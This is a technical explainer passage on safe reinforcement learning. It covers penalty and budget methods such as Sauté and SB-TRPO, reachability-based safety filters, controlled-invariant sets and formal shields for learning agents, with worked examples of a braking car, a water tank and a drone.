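A computer cannot train with an infinite penalty, so the penalty n must be finite. For finite n, Sootla and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs only the current state and the remaining budget, and that the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. The proof assumes bounded costs and transitions that vary smoothly enough. It does not show that the best policy for a particular n never exceeds the budget. With n = 200, a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the budget on the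 last step adds at most 0.0002 to the expected penalty, so the optimal policy would accept that risk for any larger gain. In experiments on a double-pendulum task, increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

The Sauté RL paper evaluated each method with five training runs and 100 episodes per trained policy. On a pendulum task, every episode of the Sauté policies stayed within budget, and the paper describes these policies as safe with probability one. But 100 episodes within budget cannot rule out a 2% failure rate for a given policy. In a harder navigation task from Safety Gym, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

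Separate figures from training show how much the method nevertheless improved the tail. In the navigation task with a simple "point" robot, the budget was 20:

| Method | Return | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR constraint, worst 1% | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0 | 33 |
| Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |

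The Lagrangian method and CPO met the budget on average, but at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost of 52 or more. The CVaR method removed most of these episodes, though its worst 1% still had an average cost of at least 33. Sauté lost little return and had zero cost in about 99% of episodes. Its average cost was 0.19, however, so the remaining 1% must have had an average cost of about 19 or more.

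In another test, the network did not receive the remaining budget as input. On the double pendulum, the policy then left much of its budget unused and did the task considerably worse, as one would expect from McMahan and Zhu's argument. Including the remaining budget in the input also makes the budget adjustable after training. Sootla and colleagues trained one policy on budgets drawn from 5 to 100, then chose a budget at the start of each test episode. Sauté does not prevent violations during training, and the larger state can increase the amount of data it needs.

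### What the learner must know in advance

Castellano and colleagues avoid the penalty by calculating which actions fit within the agent's remaining damage budget. For each state and action, they find the smallest budget that is sure to cover all future damage if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The calculation starts with every value at zero and updates the values repeatedly. Each update takes the smallest budget needed from each possible next state, adds one if the move there can cause damage, and keeps the largest total. An agent that only picks actions whose required budget is no larger than its remaining budget stays within its budget with probability one.

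The result depends only on which transitions are possible, so the agent does not have to estimate their probabilities. It does have to observe every possible transition at least once. If each has a probability of at least μ, the required number of samples for each state and action is

(1/μ) ln(2S²A/δ),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and δ is the permitted chance of missing a transition. With 1,000 states, five actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,000 samples for each of 5,000 state–action pairs, or 96 million in total. Transitions rarer than μ fall outside the guarantee, and a camera image has far too many possible values for such a table.

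Respecting a hard limit while still learning takes even more prior knowledge. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assumes that the learner starts with a known set of safe moves and a list of the states that could follow each action. Without the safe moves, the learner could not complete its first episode safely. It may enter a dangerous state if the list omits that state, and it may never try the best action if the list includes a state that cannot follow.

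Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, drop the assumption of known safe actions, which makes violations during learning unavoidable. They prove that, in the worst case, total violation grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. Their algorithm achieves that rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so running four times as many episodes roughly doubles the total violation. They count only the amounts above the limit, so costs below it can't offset violations. If the cost alternated between 1 above the limit and 1 below it over 100 episodes, the differences would sum to zero, but the learner would have broken the limit 50 times.

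### A budget of exactly zero

A zero cost budget is also equivalent to a hard constraint when costs vary in size and the sum is discounted. Let C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where every cost is non-negative and γ is positive. If all costs are zero with probability one, then so is C, and E[C] = 0.

For the other direction, suppose that a positive cost occurs at some step with positive probability. There are only countably many steps, so at least one particular step t must have a positive probability of a positive cost. For some small enough number b > 0, the probability p that cₜ is at least b is then also positive. Since no other cost can be negative,

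E[C] ≥ γᵗ × b × p > 0.

If costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero rules out every violation that has positive probability. Otherwise, a negative cost in one episode could cancel a positive cost in another.

The same inequality shows why the equivalence helps little in practice. With γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-million chance of a crash at step 500 adds less than seven billionths to the expected cost, which is too little for any training run to distinguish from zero.

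### Learning with a zero budget

Setting the budget to zero also interferes with the training algorithms. Measured cost cannot be negative, so with a zero budget the multiplier in the Lagrangian method can never decrease. According to *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025), the result is very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. A small value can permit unsafe behaviour, while a large one can make the policy permanently overcautious.

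CPO has a different problem, which an example with two states illustrates. In the first state, one action leads to the second state, where the same action is unsafe. The useful and safe behaviour is to take that action in the first state and a different one in the second. Let p be the probability that the policy goes on to the second state and q the probability that it then acts unsafely. If an unsafe action costs 1, the expected cost is pq. While this is above zero, CPO updates the policy to reduce it as much as possible. Raising p would increase the cost as long as q is positive, and q cannot reach zero in a finite number of updates, because CPO's measure of distance between policies becomes infinite when an action that was possible becomes impossible. CPO therefore never learns to go on to the second state more often.

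At each update, their algorithm SB-TRPO, published in December 2025 and later revised, works out the largest cost reduction available from a small change of policy, requires only a fraction β of it, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Suppose p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, so the cost pq is 0.02, and the largest available reduction would lower p to 0.08 and q to 0.1, for a cost of 0.008. With β = 0.75, the update has to cut the cost by at least 0.75 × 0.012 = 0.009, to at most 0.011. Raising p to 0.11 while lowering q to 0.1 meets this requirement, so the policy becomes safer and also goes on more often. Setting β = 1 gives CPO with a zero budget.

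Kanwar and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest achievable level. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest achievable at that cost. The theorem assumes that each update solves its problem exactly, and it describes the limit of infinitely many updates. In the two-state example, q is still positive after any finite number of updates.

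The practical algorithm computes one step that would most increase reward and another that would most reduce cost, then combines them, giving the second just enough weight to reduce cost by the required amount. Both steps rely on estimates from sampled episodes.

Kanwar and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five training runs of 20 million steps each. The other methods all had a budget of zero. "Safe episodes" below are those without any violation, and "safe reward" is the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero.

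| Task | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | Safe reward | Average cost | CPO: safe episodes | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 8.0 | 77% | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 14 | 93% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 18 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 18 | 82% | −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% | 880 |
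| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 48 | 0.87 | 99% | −3.8 |

On the Goal tasks, the older methods tended either to violate the constraint or to stop doing the task. In Car Goal, CPO's robot avoided the area where it was supposed to work. A method called CUP earned the highest raw reward on Point Goal, 7.2, but only 15% of its episodes were safe. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better on most tasks, though CPO did equally well on Hopper Velocity.

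It still had violations in about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks. On Point Goal, 32% of episodes were unsafe and the average cost over all episodes was 18, so the average cost of an unsafe episode was about 56. Even in Car Circle, policies that had nearly reached zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while during training, because the update does not depend on how close a safe policy is to the boundary.

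Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 also gave safer final policies that earned less reward. In a variant that used a learned value estimate, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 on Car Goal increased the share of safe episodes from 40% to 62% and cut safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. In theory, β affects only how training reaches the safest policy, but in these experiments it was a setting to tune, much like the positive cost budgets that Kanwar and colleagues reject. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

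### What training can certify

A training objective determines which policy is optimal, whether or not the learner can find it. Changing the objective can make the trained network much safer, as Sauté's results show, but it provides no guarantee about a suboptimal network.

Testing the finished network can provide statistical evidence that it satisfies a chance constraint. If the maximum cost per episode is known, enough tests can also bound the average cost and the CVaR. Testing cannot confirm that a requirement holds with probability one, however many episodes finish without a violation, though a single violation refutes it.

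Confirming that a policy meets such a requirement requires knowing what each action could lead to. Castellano and colleagues' table of minimum budgets provides this information for a small, fully explored problem. The table would be equally valid for a policy trained only for reward, provided that something outside the network blocked any action whose minimum budget exceeded the budget remaining.

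## What a hard guarantee asserts

A safety filter must do more than check whether a proposed action would put the machine in the failure set at the next step, because failure is already unavoidable from some states outside that set.

### A car that is lost before it hits anything

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop. Its speed falls steadily to 0, so it averages 10 m/s and covers 40 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), which here is 400/10.

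If the gap is 39 m, the car has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. With full braking, it hits the wall after about 3.4 seconds at 3.2 m/s, and with gentler braking it hits sooner and at a higher speed. Suppose a filter checks ten actions a second and predicts only the next state. At a constant 20 m/s the car covers 2 m between checks, so the predicted gap is 37 m and the filter lets the car coast. The filter first blocks coasting when the gap is 1 m. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 19.7 m/s.

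An action that breaks no constraint now can still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the established term *inevitable collision states* for cases like the 39 m gap. A filter has to keep the car out of these states as well as away from the wall.

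### Controlled-invariant sets

A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside the set under every disturbance within the assumed limits. The set of all collision-free states of the car is not controlled-invariant, because it includes states from which the car cannot avoid hitting the wall, such as traveling at 20 m/s with a 39 m gap. The states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall form a controlled-invariant set, because the car can hold its brakes and stay there.

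So do all the states in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance, d > v²/(2a). Under full braking, each metre the car travels shortens the gap and the stopping distance by one metre each, so the difference between them stays the same. A car at 20 m/s with a 50 m gap has 10 m to spare, and it still has 10 m to spare when it stops. (With a gap of exactly 40 m it would stop with its bumper against the wall, which counts as contact here.)

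The union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant, because from each state the system can take an action that keeps it in the original set containing that state. The permitted states therefore have a single largest controlled-invariant subset, as *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) notes. For a car moving towards the wall, this set contains exactly the states with d > v²/(2a). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) works through the same example and calls this set the *viability kernel*.

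No filter can guarantee safety from outside the largest controlled-invariant set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that if the system starts outside this set, no policy that acts on the current state can avoid failure with probability one. If some policy could, the states from which it succeeds would form a controlled-invariant set, and adding them to the largest one would make it larger, which is a contradiction. When disturbances are random, though, a system that starts outside the set may still avoid failure by chance.

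### Computing the set backwards

The standard algorithm starts with all states outside the failure set. It removes every state where all available actions could lead out of the remaining set, then repeats this with the smaller set until there are no more states to remove.

To see it work on the car, let the car choose an action once a second and consider speeds in multiples of 5 m/s. Full braking is always the safest choice, so it is the only action that needs checking. One second of it takes the car from 20 to 15 m/s over 17.5 m, from 15 to 10 over 12.5 m, from 10 to 5 over 7.5 m, and from 5 to a stop over 2.5 m. After each round, the algorithm has removed all gaps up to the length shown:

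| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0 m | 7.5 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 15 m/s | 0 m | 12.5 m | 20 m | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 0 m | 17.5 m | 30 m | 37.5 m | 40 m |

In round 2, for example, a car at 20 m/s travels 17.5 m in its first second of braking, which slows it to 15 m/s. Round 1 requires more than 12.5 m at that speed, so the car needs more than 30 m in total. A fifth round changes none of the values, and the final column matches v²/(2a).

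Round k removes the states from which failure can be forced within k steps. Round 4 removes the 39 m gap, because the car would hit the wall during the fourth second. An engineer who stopped after round 3 would wrongly treat that gap as safe. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) describes the general problem, which is that the intermediate sets are not themselves invariant and the procedure may never finish. It would not finish here if the car's speed had no upper limit, because each extra 5 m/s takes one more round to settle. Alternatively, one can start from a small set already known to be controlled-invariant, such as the states at rest, and add states that can reach it safely. Every intermediate set is then controlled-invariant, though it may be much smaller than the largest such set.

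### The reachability value function

The backward computation can also record how close each state comes to failure. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is positive outside the failure set, such as the gap to the wall. The *reachability value function* V(s) is the smallest margin along the future trajectory if the controller does as well as it can:

V(s) = max over actions of [ min over time of g ].

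For a car moving towards the wall, V = d − v²/(2a). At 20 m/s, V is +10 m for a gap of 50 m and −1 m for a gap of 39 m, where the car would need one more metre to stop. The sign of V shows whether the car can still stop safely from its current state.

A computer finds V by starting with V = g and repeatedly applying

V(s) ← min{ g(s), max over actions of [ min over disturbances of V(s′) ] },

where s′ is the next state. With one-second steps, the estimate for the 39 m gap falls from 39 to 21.5, 9, 1.5 and finally −1. In continuous time, the corresponding rule is a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and the method is known as *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*.

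*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between two players. One controls the system and tries to avoid failure. The other chooses the disturbance and tries to cause failure, knowing the controller's current action. The second player has this knowledge because a guarantee has to cover the worst gust of wind that could occur for the action just chosen, even though wind does not respond to a driver. In the paper's example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, and the second aircraft's manoeuvres are the disturbance.

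The usual way to solve the equation is to store V at the points of a grid, which limits the method to small systems. With 101 points per variable, two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion. Storing one number at each point of the six-variable grid would take several terabytes, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and its grid would have about 10²⁸ points. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables, and Oh and colleagues put it at six.

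Faster hardware helps mainly below that limit. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solved a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on one graphics card, fast enough to recompute the set as a robot discovers new obstacles. The grid had only 31 points per variable, and with 51 the calculation took 222 milliseconds. Adding two more variables at 31 points each would multiply the number of grid points by 961. Learned approximations can handle many more variables, up to 80 in the benchmarks in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026), but an approximation error can give an unsafe state a positive value.

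### The perfect filter

Let Ω be the largest controlled-invariant set. In a state inside Ω, an action is safe if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω. Oh and colleagues define a *perfect*, or least restrictive, safety filter by two conditions that hold throughout Ω:

1. Whatever action the policy proposes, the filter outputs a safe one.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

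Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m and makes ten decisions a second. Coasting for one step would leave a gap of 39 m, which is too short to stop in, so the filter blocks it. Braking at 5 m/s² is safe, as is any braking above about 2.5 m/s², so the filter must allow these actions. With a gap of 60 m, it would let the car coast or even speed up a little. The definition does not specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one, so a designer might choose full braking or the safe action closest to the policy's proposal.

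Many descriptions of the filter use continuous time. The rule in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) allows any action while V is positive and switches to the safest action when V reaches zero. A controller that acts only at intervals cannot wait for V to reach zero. With a gap of 41 m, V is +1 m, but one step of coasting takes it to −1 m without the controller observing zero. The controller therefore has to apply the check to the next state.

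A filter that enforces a smaller controlled-invariant set is just as safe. For example, one filter could keep the car stationary, and another could limit it to 5 m/s and brake in time to avoid the wall. Both satisfy the hard constraint, but they violate the second condition because they block many safe actions.

The proof that the perfect filter works is a short induction:

- The first state is in Ω.
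- Suppose the state at step t is in Ω. Some safe action exists, because Ω is controlled-invariant, and the filter outputs one. By the definition of a safe action, every possible state at step t + 1 is in Ω.
- The state is therefore in Ω at every step. Since Ω contains no failure states, the system never fails.

This argument does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is badly trained, still learning or choosing actions at random. The guarantee is also equally strong at every step, whereas a discounted cost constraint weakens with time.

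The induction covers only the moments when the filter acts, so a drone could clip a post between two checks and be clear of it at both. For the car, checking the end of each step is enough, because the gap to the wall only shrinks as the car approaches. In other systems, the prediction has to cover the whole interval between checks.

### What the guarantee depends on

The result is a conditional statement: *if the premises below hold, no trajectory enters the failure set, whatever the policy proposes.*

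1. **Safe start.** The system starts inside Ω. A filter switched on at 20 m/s with a 39 m gap can reduce the speed of the impact but cannot prevent it.
2. **Correct model.** The real next state is always among those the model predicts. The brakes deliver the deceleration the calculation assumes.
3. **Bounded disturbances.** Wind, slopes and other outside influences stay within the limits used to compute Ω.
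4. **Known state.** The filter has the true gap and speed, or error bounds that it takes into account. *Physical AI* makes the same demand of any working filter: recent estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty.
5. **Complete failure set.** Every outcome that must never happen is in F. A filter computed for the wall offers no protection to a pedestrian in front of it.
6. **A filter that is always active and in time.** Every action passes through it, and it finishes before the action is due. At 20 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 2 m.

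Engineers often record such conditions as an *operational design domain*, a statement of where and under what assumptions a system is expected to operate safely.

An expected-cost constraint also holds only under the conditions of training. But most of the hard guarantee's premises concern brakes, sensors and software timing, which engineers can test without knowing anything about the neural network. Engineers also don't have to repeat the safety proof when someone retrains the policy, a practical advantage that Hobbs and colleagues stress.

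The premises may hold only with some probability. If all six hold on all but one in a million approaches, at most one approach in a million ends in a collision. Someone still has to estimate that failure rate. The actual collision rate may be lower, since a car far from the wall can brake weakly for a moment and still stop in time.

### When disturbances have no limit

The induction requires bounded disturbances. Many models instead use normally distributed noise, which makes very large disturbances extremely unlikely but still possible. If such noise acts directly on the gap, every action has some chance of putting the car into the wall. No action is then strictly safe, so the backward computation removes every state in its first round, and the largest controlled-invariant set is empty.

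Even a tiny risk adds up if it never goes away. Suppose that at every step, whatever the controller does and whatever has happened so far, the probability of failure is at least one in a million. The probability of getting through a million steps is then at most

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the system fails with a probability of at least about 63%. At ten steps a second, a million steps take less than 28 hours. After ten million steps the probability of failure is above 99.99%, and it approaches one as the run continues.

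*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which no controller can guarantee safety. At each step, the system's position is the controller's choice plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the safe positions lie between −1 and 1. Even if the controller always makes the best choice, which is zero, the system leaves the safe range about 32% of the time. Over ten steps, the probability that it leaves at least once is about 98%.

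The argument holds only if the risk at each step stays above some fixed level. If a robot drives away from a hazard and its risk starts at one in a million and halves at every step, its total risk never exceeds two in a million. A system that must stay within a bounded region under constant unbounded noise cannot reduce its risk this way. According to *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), it will eventually leave the region with probability one.

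For such systems, the most that a designer can promise is a limit on the probability of failure over a stated number of steps. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, use a formula for the risk that each step may carry. To keep the probability of failure over N steps at or below ε, it is enough that the risk at each step is no more than

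1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N).

Limiting the chance of failure to 1% over an hour of driving, or 36,000 steps, means limiting it to about 2.8 in ten million per step. A controller exactly at this limit could have another 1% chance of failing in the next hour.

A designer can also choose a bound on the noise and compute a hard guarantee for everything below it. Real gusts do have some maximum force, so the infinite tail of the normal distribution is partly a mathematical convenience. But a bound large enough to cover every conceivable gust makes Ω smaller, so the filter brakes earlier even on calm days. With a tighter bound, the risk is that a gust exceeds it and violates the proof's assumption. If independent gusts exceed the bound once in a million steps on average, there is again a 63% chance that at least one will within a million steps. The proof does not cover the car at that moment, although the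 gust will cause a collision only if the car is close enough to the edge of Ω.

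## Shields computed from a formal specification

A shield is a safety filter that a program derives from a safety rule written in logic and a finite model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build one for a learning agent. The method uses the same backward computation that finds the largest controlled-invariant set. It can also enforce rules about the order and timing of events, such as how long a valve must stay open.

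### A rule for a water tank

The main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second, and flows in only when the inlet valve is open, at 1 to 2 litres a second. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer does not know, so a learning agent has to discover how to run the valve efficiently. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

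Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, the rule for a newly opened valve is

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

This formula means that whenever the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it stays open for the two steps after that. A matching formula applies to closing the valve, and G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) require the water level to stay above 0 and below 100 at all times.

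These are all *safety* rules in the technical sense, which means that every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. The method covers only safety rules. "The tank is eventually full" is not one, because a tank that is not full yet might still fill up.

A standard algorithm translates the rules into a *safety automaton*, a small machine that reads a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. For the valve, the automaton records the current setting and how long the valve has held it (one second, two seconds, or at least three), which gives six combinations.

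### The model and the game

The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified model of how the environment can behave. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment could do. The tank's abstraction tracks the water level, which in one second rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. It leaves out the heater, which is irrelevant to the rules.

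The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. Every second, the environment player picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system player responds with a valve setting. The system player wins if the game never enters an error state.

The tank's game has 602 states. Six valve situations times 100 water levels, plus two special states, would give that number. One special state is the error state, and Alshiekh and colleagues call the other the "paradise state". The game enters the paradise state when the environment does something the abstraction rules out, and the system player then wins automatically. This setup is reasonable because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. It also means that the finished shield allows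 every action once an observation has contradicted the model.

The *winning region* contains the states from which the system player can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment player does. It is the largest controlled-invariant set of the game, and the program finds it by the usual backward computation.

### Where level 93 comes from

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A newly opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 2 litres a second can flow in while none flows out. The level can therefore rise by 6 litres before the valve is allowed to close. It must stay below 100 litres, which in whole litres means at most 99, and 99 − 6 = 93.

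The lower limit works the same way. A newly closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time. The lowest permitted level is 1 litre, so the shield allows closing only at 4 litres or more.

| Action | Level now | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 | Allows it |
| Open | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | Blocks it |
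| Close | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Allows it |
| Close | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Blocks it |

The levels in the table are for the worst case. At 94 litres the tank would probably not overflow, since some water usually flows out, but the abstraction does not rule out the worst case. The program computes the numbers 93 and 4 from the rules and the flow rates. If the valve had to hold its setting for five seconds, the same program would return 89 and 6.

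### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Before the agent chooses an action at each step, a *preemptive* shield computes the list of actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region. The agent then picks from that list. At 94 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only "keep closed".

A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. It passes a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. In the basic version, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance for each situation. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

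The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield depends mainly on the agent. A preemptive shield lets the agent pick the best of the safe actions, but the learning algorithm must be able to handle a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. A post-posed shield works with any policy, including one that can't be retrained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. What the agent learns depends on how it is credited for actions the shield corrects, but the shield has to stay on after training however that credit is assigned.

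### Correctness and minimal interference

The proof of correctness uses the same induction as for the perfect filter, with the winning region as the set the game never leaves. An error can occur only after the environment does something the abstraction excluded.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. If it blocks an action, then after that action the environment player could force a violation in finitely many steps, using only behaviour that the abstraction allows. The proof constructs a second environment that is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which every finite sequence of events that the abstraction allows has a positive probability. In that environment, taking the action creates a positive probability of a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore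 fail in at least one environment it was supposed to cover.

"Minimal" here is relative to the abstraction. If the tank's real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to at most 98.5 litres, which is safe, but a shield built for inflows of up to 2 litres a second would still block it.

### What the first experiments showed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task, and every shield computation time they report is two seconds or less. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, which the robot was not allowed to stay on for more than two steps in a row, and the other had a second robot to avoid. Only the unshielded robots received penalties for breaking the rules. In a water tank task, learners with and without a shield both found an optimal policy,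 but those with a shield found it much sooner.

In a simple driving task, a car had to circle a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. That was enough because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, which gave it a turning radius of about 23 pixels.

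The fourth task was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule and one other without affecting the score. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the game's simulator. A shield on a real submarine would depend on sensors for this information.

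These results confirm the theory on small problems with accurate models. In the grid worlds, the abstraction described the environment exactly, so the results are little evidence of how hard it is to write a good abstraction for a complicated machine.

### Someone has to write the model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, the shield needs some information about that dependence.

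*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives the effort of modelling the environment as one reason why few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, nine years after the original paper. The designer has to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language, leave out every detail that does not affect safety, and make sure the simplified model still supports the guarantee. The designer must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, and an error in that function could make the shield check the wrong state.

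The other obstacle was software. Pranger and Könighofer know of only one tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own program Tempest, and users previously had to connect it to their learning code by hand. With Pranger and Könighofer's new library, TempestPy, users can do this in a few lines of Python. The library also includes a set of small grid worlds and generates their models automatically, but someone still has to write the model for any other environment.

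### Too many states, and shields computed on the fly

The second drawback is that the number of game states grows exponentially with the number of components, as in a reachability grid. If one water tank needs about 600 states, two tanks that share a supply pipe need about 360,000 and three need about 216 million.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, point out that even looking up an action in such a large table can delay the agent. Their alternative, *online shielding*, computes only the part of the shield that the agent is about to need. One of their examples is a robot that inspects machines in a factory while other vehicles carry parts around. The robot makes a decision only at the end of each corridor, so the computer can use the time that the robot spends in the corridor:

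1. When the robot enters a corridor, the program builds a small model that starts from the current positions of all the vehicles. It covers the rest of the corridor and a fixed number of steps beyond it.
2. The other vehicles' decisions have known probabilities in this model. For each route that the robot could take at the end of the corridor, the program calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the model's horizon.
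3. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that are too risky compared with the safest one.

If another vehicle makes a decision in the meantime, the program can repeat the calculation from the new positions, with less uncertainty than before.

This approach can handle large or changing environments, but its guarantee is weaker. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the calculation has no maximum running time. The agent must therefore be able to wait for the answer. A service robot can wait at the end of a corridor, but a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is almost no time to calculate, and the small models become too large.

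The limited horizon may also let the agent enter a situation in which every available action is dangerous, because the danger lay just beyond the horizon when it chose its route. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions. They avoid an unlimited horizon because the long-run probability of a violation is often one and model errors add up over time.

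### When every action carries some risk

A strict shield treats an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to failure. On a slippery floor, almost every step near a pit counts as unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with slippery patches and a pit, a strict shield allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that had learned to maximise reward.

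The obvious remedy is to allow small risks. Let the *risk* of an action be the probability of ever reaching the failure set if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A *δ-shield* allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest available action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do.

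The rule judges each action separately, and the permitted risks can add up. Heck and colleagues show this with a small example, which one can picture as a drone crossing three zones. Flying directly through a zone destroys the drone with probability 10%. The first two zones each have a safe detour, but the third does not. If the drone's total risk may be at most 20%, it can take the direct route through one of the first two zones, for a total of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Taking the direct route through both raises the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds the limit.

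In the first zone, the safest choice carries a 10% risk, from the unavoidable third zone, and the direct route carries 19%. The same numbers apply in the second zone if the drone gets that far. With δ = 0.5, the shield compares 0.5 × 19% = 9.5% with 10% and allows the direct route both times, so the drone exceeds its limit. No other value of δ solves the problem, because the shield allows both direct routes up to about 0.53 and neither above that.

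A fixed threshold has the same weakness. TempestPy, for example, allows an action if its risk is below a threshold the user chooses. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. With a threshold of 20%, each direct route is allowed because its risk is 19%, and the total risk is again 27.1%.

The δ-shield has another problem when some action carries no risk. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so the shield blocks every action with positive risk, as a strict shield would. An additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, avoids this problem but still lets risks accumulate.

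### Why no shield can do both jobs

A strict shield makes every policy safe and never changes one that was already safe. Heck and colleagues proved in May 2026 that a shield cannot, in general, do both if "safe" means keeping the probability of failure below a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof needs only five states. A fair coin flip sends a robot to the left or right room. Each room has two doors, one harmless and one that always destroys the robot. The robot is allowed to fail with probability at most 50%.

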